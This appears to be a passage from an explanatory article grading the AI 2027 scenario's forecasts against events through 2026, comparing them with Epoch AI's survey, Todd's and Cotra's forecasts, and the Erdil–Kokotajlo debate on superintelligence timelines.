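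The project converts a pace into a date by dividing the time that passes in the scenario, counted from its start in April 2025, by the pace. The calculation puts AC at the beginning of 2027 in the scenario, 1.75 years after the start. At a pace of 75%, those 1.75 years become 2.33, which puts AC in August 2027. A pace of 90% gives March 2027, and 60% gives early 2028.

The qualitative predictions for 2025 were mostly accurate. Personal-assistant agents struggled to find users, while coding agents spread quickly. Some were easy predictions, though. The scenario's account of how companies train a model to follow written principles was already true when the AI Futures Project published it.

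The predictions for mid-2026 did worse. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a national priority, but the project saw no sign of this. The project had also expected the leading American company to be secure against major criminal groups and disgruntled employees by then. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which showed no increase in the survey the project had chosen.

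Even so, progress may be faster than Lifland expected. When AI 2027 was published, his median for the superhuman coder was 2030. If progress at the current pace produced even the somewhat weaker AC in 2027, his forecast would have been too slow, although the scenario was too fast.

### Other forecasts of the same period

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, erred in the opposite direction, placing some events too late. American export controls came earlier than he predicted. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, AI also beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, whereas he had expected this in 2025. He says he wrote the scenario almost entirely from intuition. Together, the two scenarios suggest that he is good at predicting which developments will come next, but they show no consistent bias towards early or late dates.

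Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most had worked in AI or studied it, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
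| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Like the AI Futures Project, these forecasters did quite well on benchmarks but overestimated public concern. They also underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that with a correct figure they would still have forecast at most about $19 billion.

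Todd's scoring in October 2026 covered 18 months and a wider group of forecasters. He found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, though by less than superforecasters and the public, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

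In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra writes that her own January forecast of the 50% time horizon for 2026 also looked too conservative by early March. Together with Todd's results, this is good evidence that forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI's abilities and revenue, but weaker evidence about how far AI still has to go.

### What good scores say about superintelligence

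All the graded predictions concern AI that people still direct. In AI 2027, the step from automated coding to superintelligence depends on AI speeding up research by factors ranging from 5 to 2,000, and those speedups haven't yet been tested against events.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project adjusted this to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expects computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly. Both estimates assume that whatever made progress in 2025 slower than the scenario will also slow takeoff. But a company's valuation or a benchmark score could lag for reasons unrelated to how quickly AI can improve itself. Kokotajlo doesn't fully accept the assumption, since he expected takeoff to last about one year rather than two.

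A correct prediction supports one view of AI timelines only if people with rival views predicted something else, and often they didn't. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Someone can predict rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmark scores are weak evidence of the ability to do a whole job. Epoch AI gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, as an example.

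Erdil and Kokotajlo debated their forecasts on Patel's podcast in November 2026. Although both had seen the same two years of progress, Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. For 2027, he expected AI that could beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. If AI does all that in 2027 without becoming superintelligent, Erdil's view will look better than Kokotajlo's.

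Time horizons could provide an earlier test. On a typical curve that leads to a superhuman coder in March 2027, the 80% horizon reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. To get there from METR's May figure of about three hours, the horizon would have had to double roughly every six weeks. If it had kept doubling every four months, it would have reached only about 12 hours. Growth can therefore match such a curve for a year and then fall far behind it within months.

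Some limited evidence covers the stage after coding. According to Halstead, preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. That would make a quick progression from AC to SAR more plausible. But the hardest research decisions often can't be checked for months, and this kind of test leaves those out.

Sarma and colleagues say that one of the field's main weaknesses is a shortage of resolved forecasts. AI 2027 adds some, but its authors grade the predictions themselves and decide which to keep and how to weight them. They have published their estimates, so outsiders can try other choices. Sarma and colleagues also note that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because models score close to the maximum. They recommend that AI companies keep standardised records of how much AI speeds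 up their own research. Such records would be a much better basis for forecasts than occasional staff surveys.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. Its earlier documentation implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters were already assuming no such delays. Small differences between the dates before and after August may therefore reflect this change.

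The new dates also assume that nobody slows down, which makes them earlier than a forecast of what will actually happen. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown, and a one-in-three chance to a slowdown that would delay it past 2030, should give it only a 40% chance overall of arriving by 2030. If governments do intervene, nobody will know for certain whether the 60% was right.

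In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, require more openness from AI companies, and spread power among more companies and countries. By contrast, the AI Futures Project describes its goal in AI 2027 as "predictive accuracy" and says that the scenario isn't a recommendation.

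The two are easy to confuse because their titles are similar. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that Plan A is a proposal, not a prediction. The year 2040 is therefore not his new forecast, and it is 13 years away from the date he gave in November.
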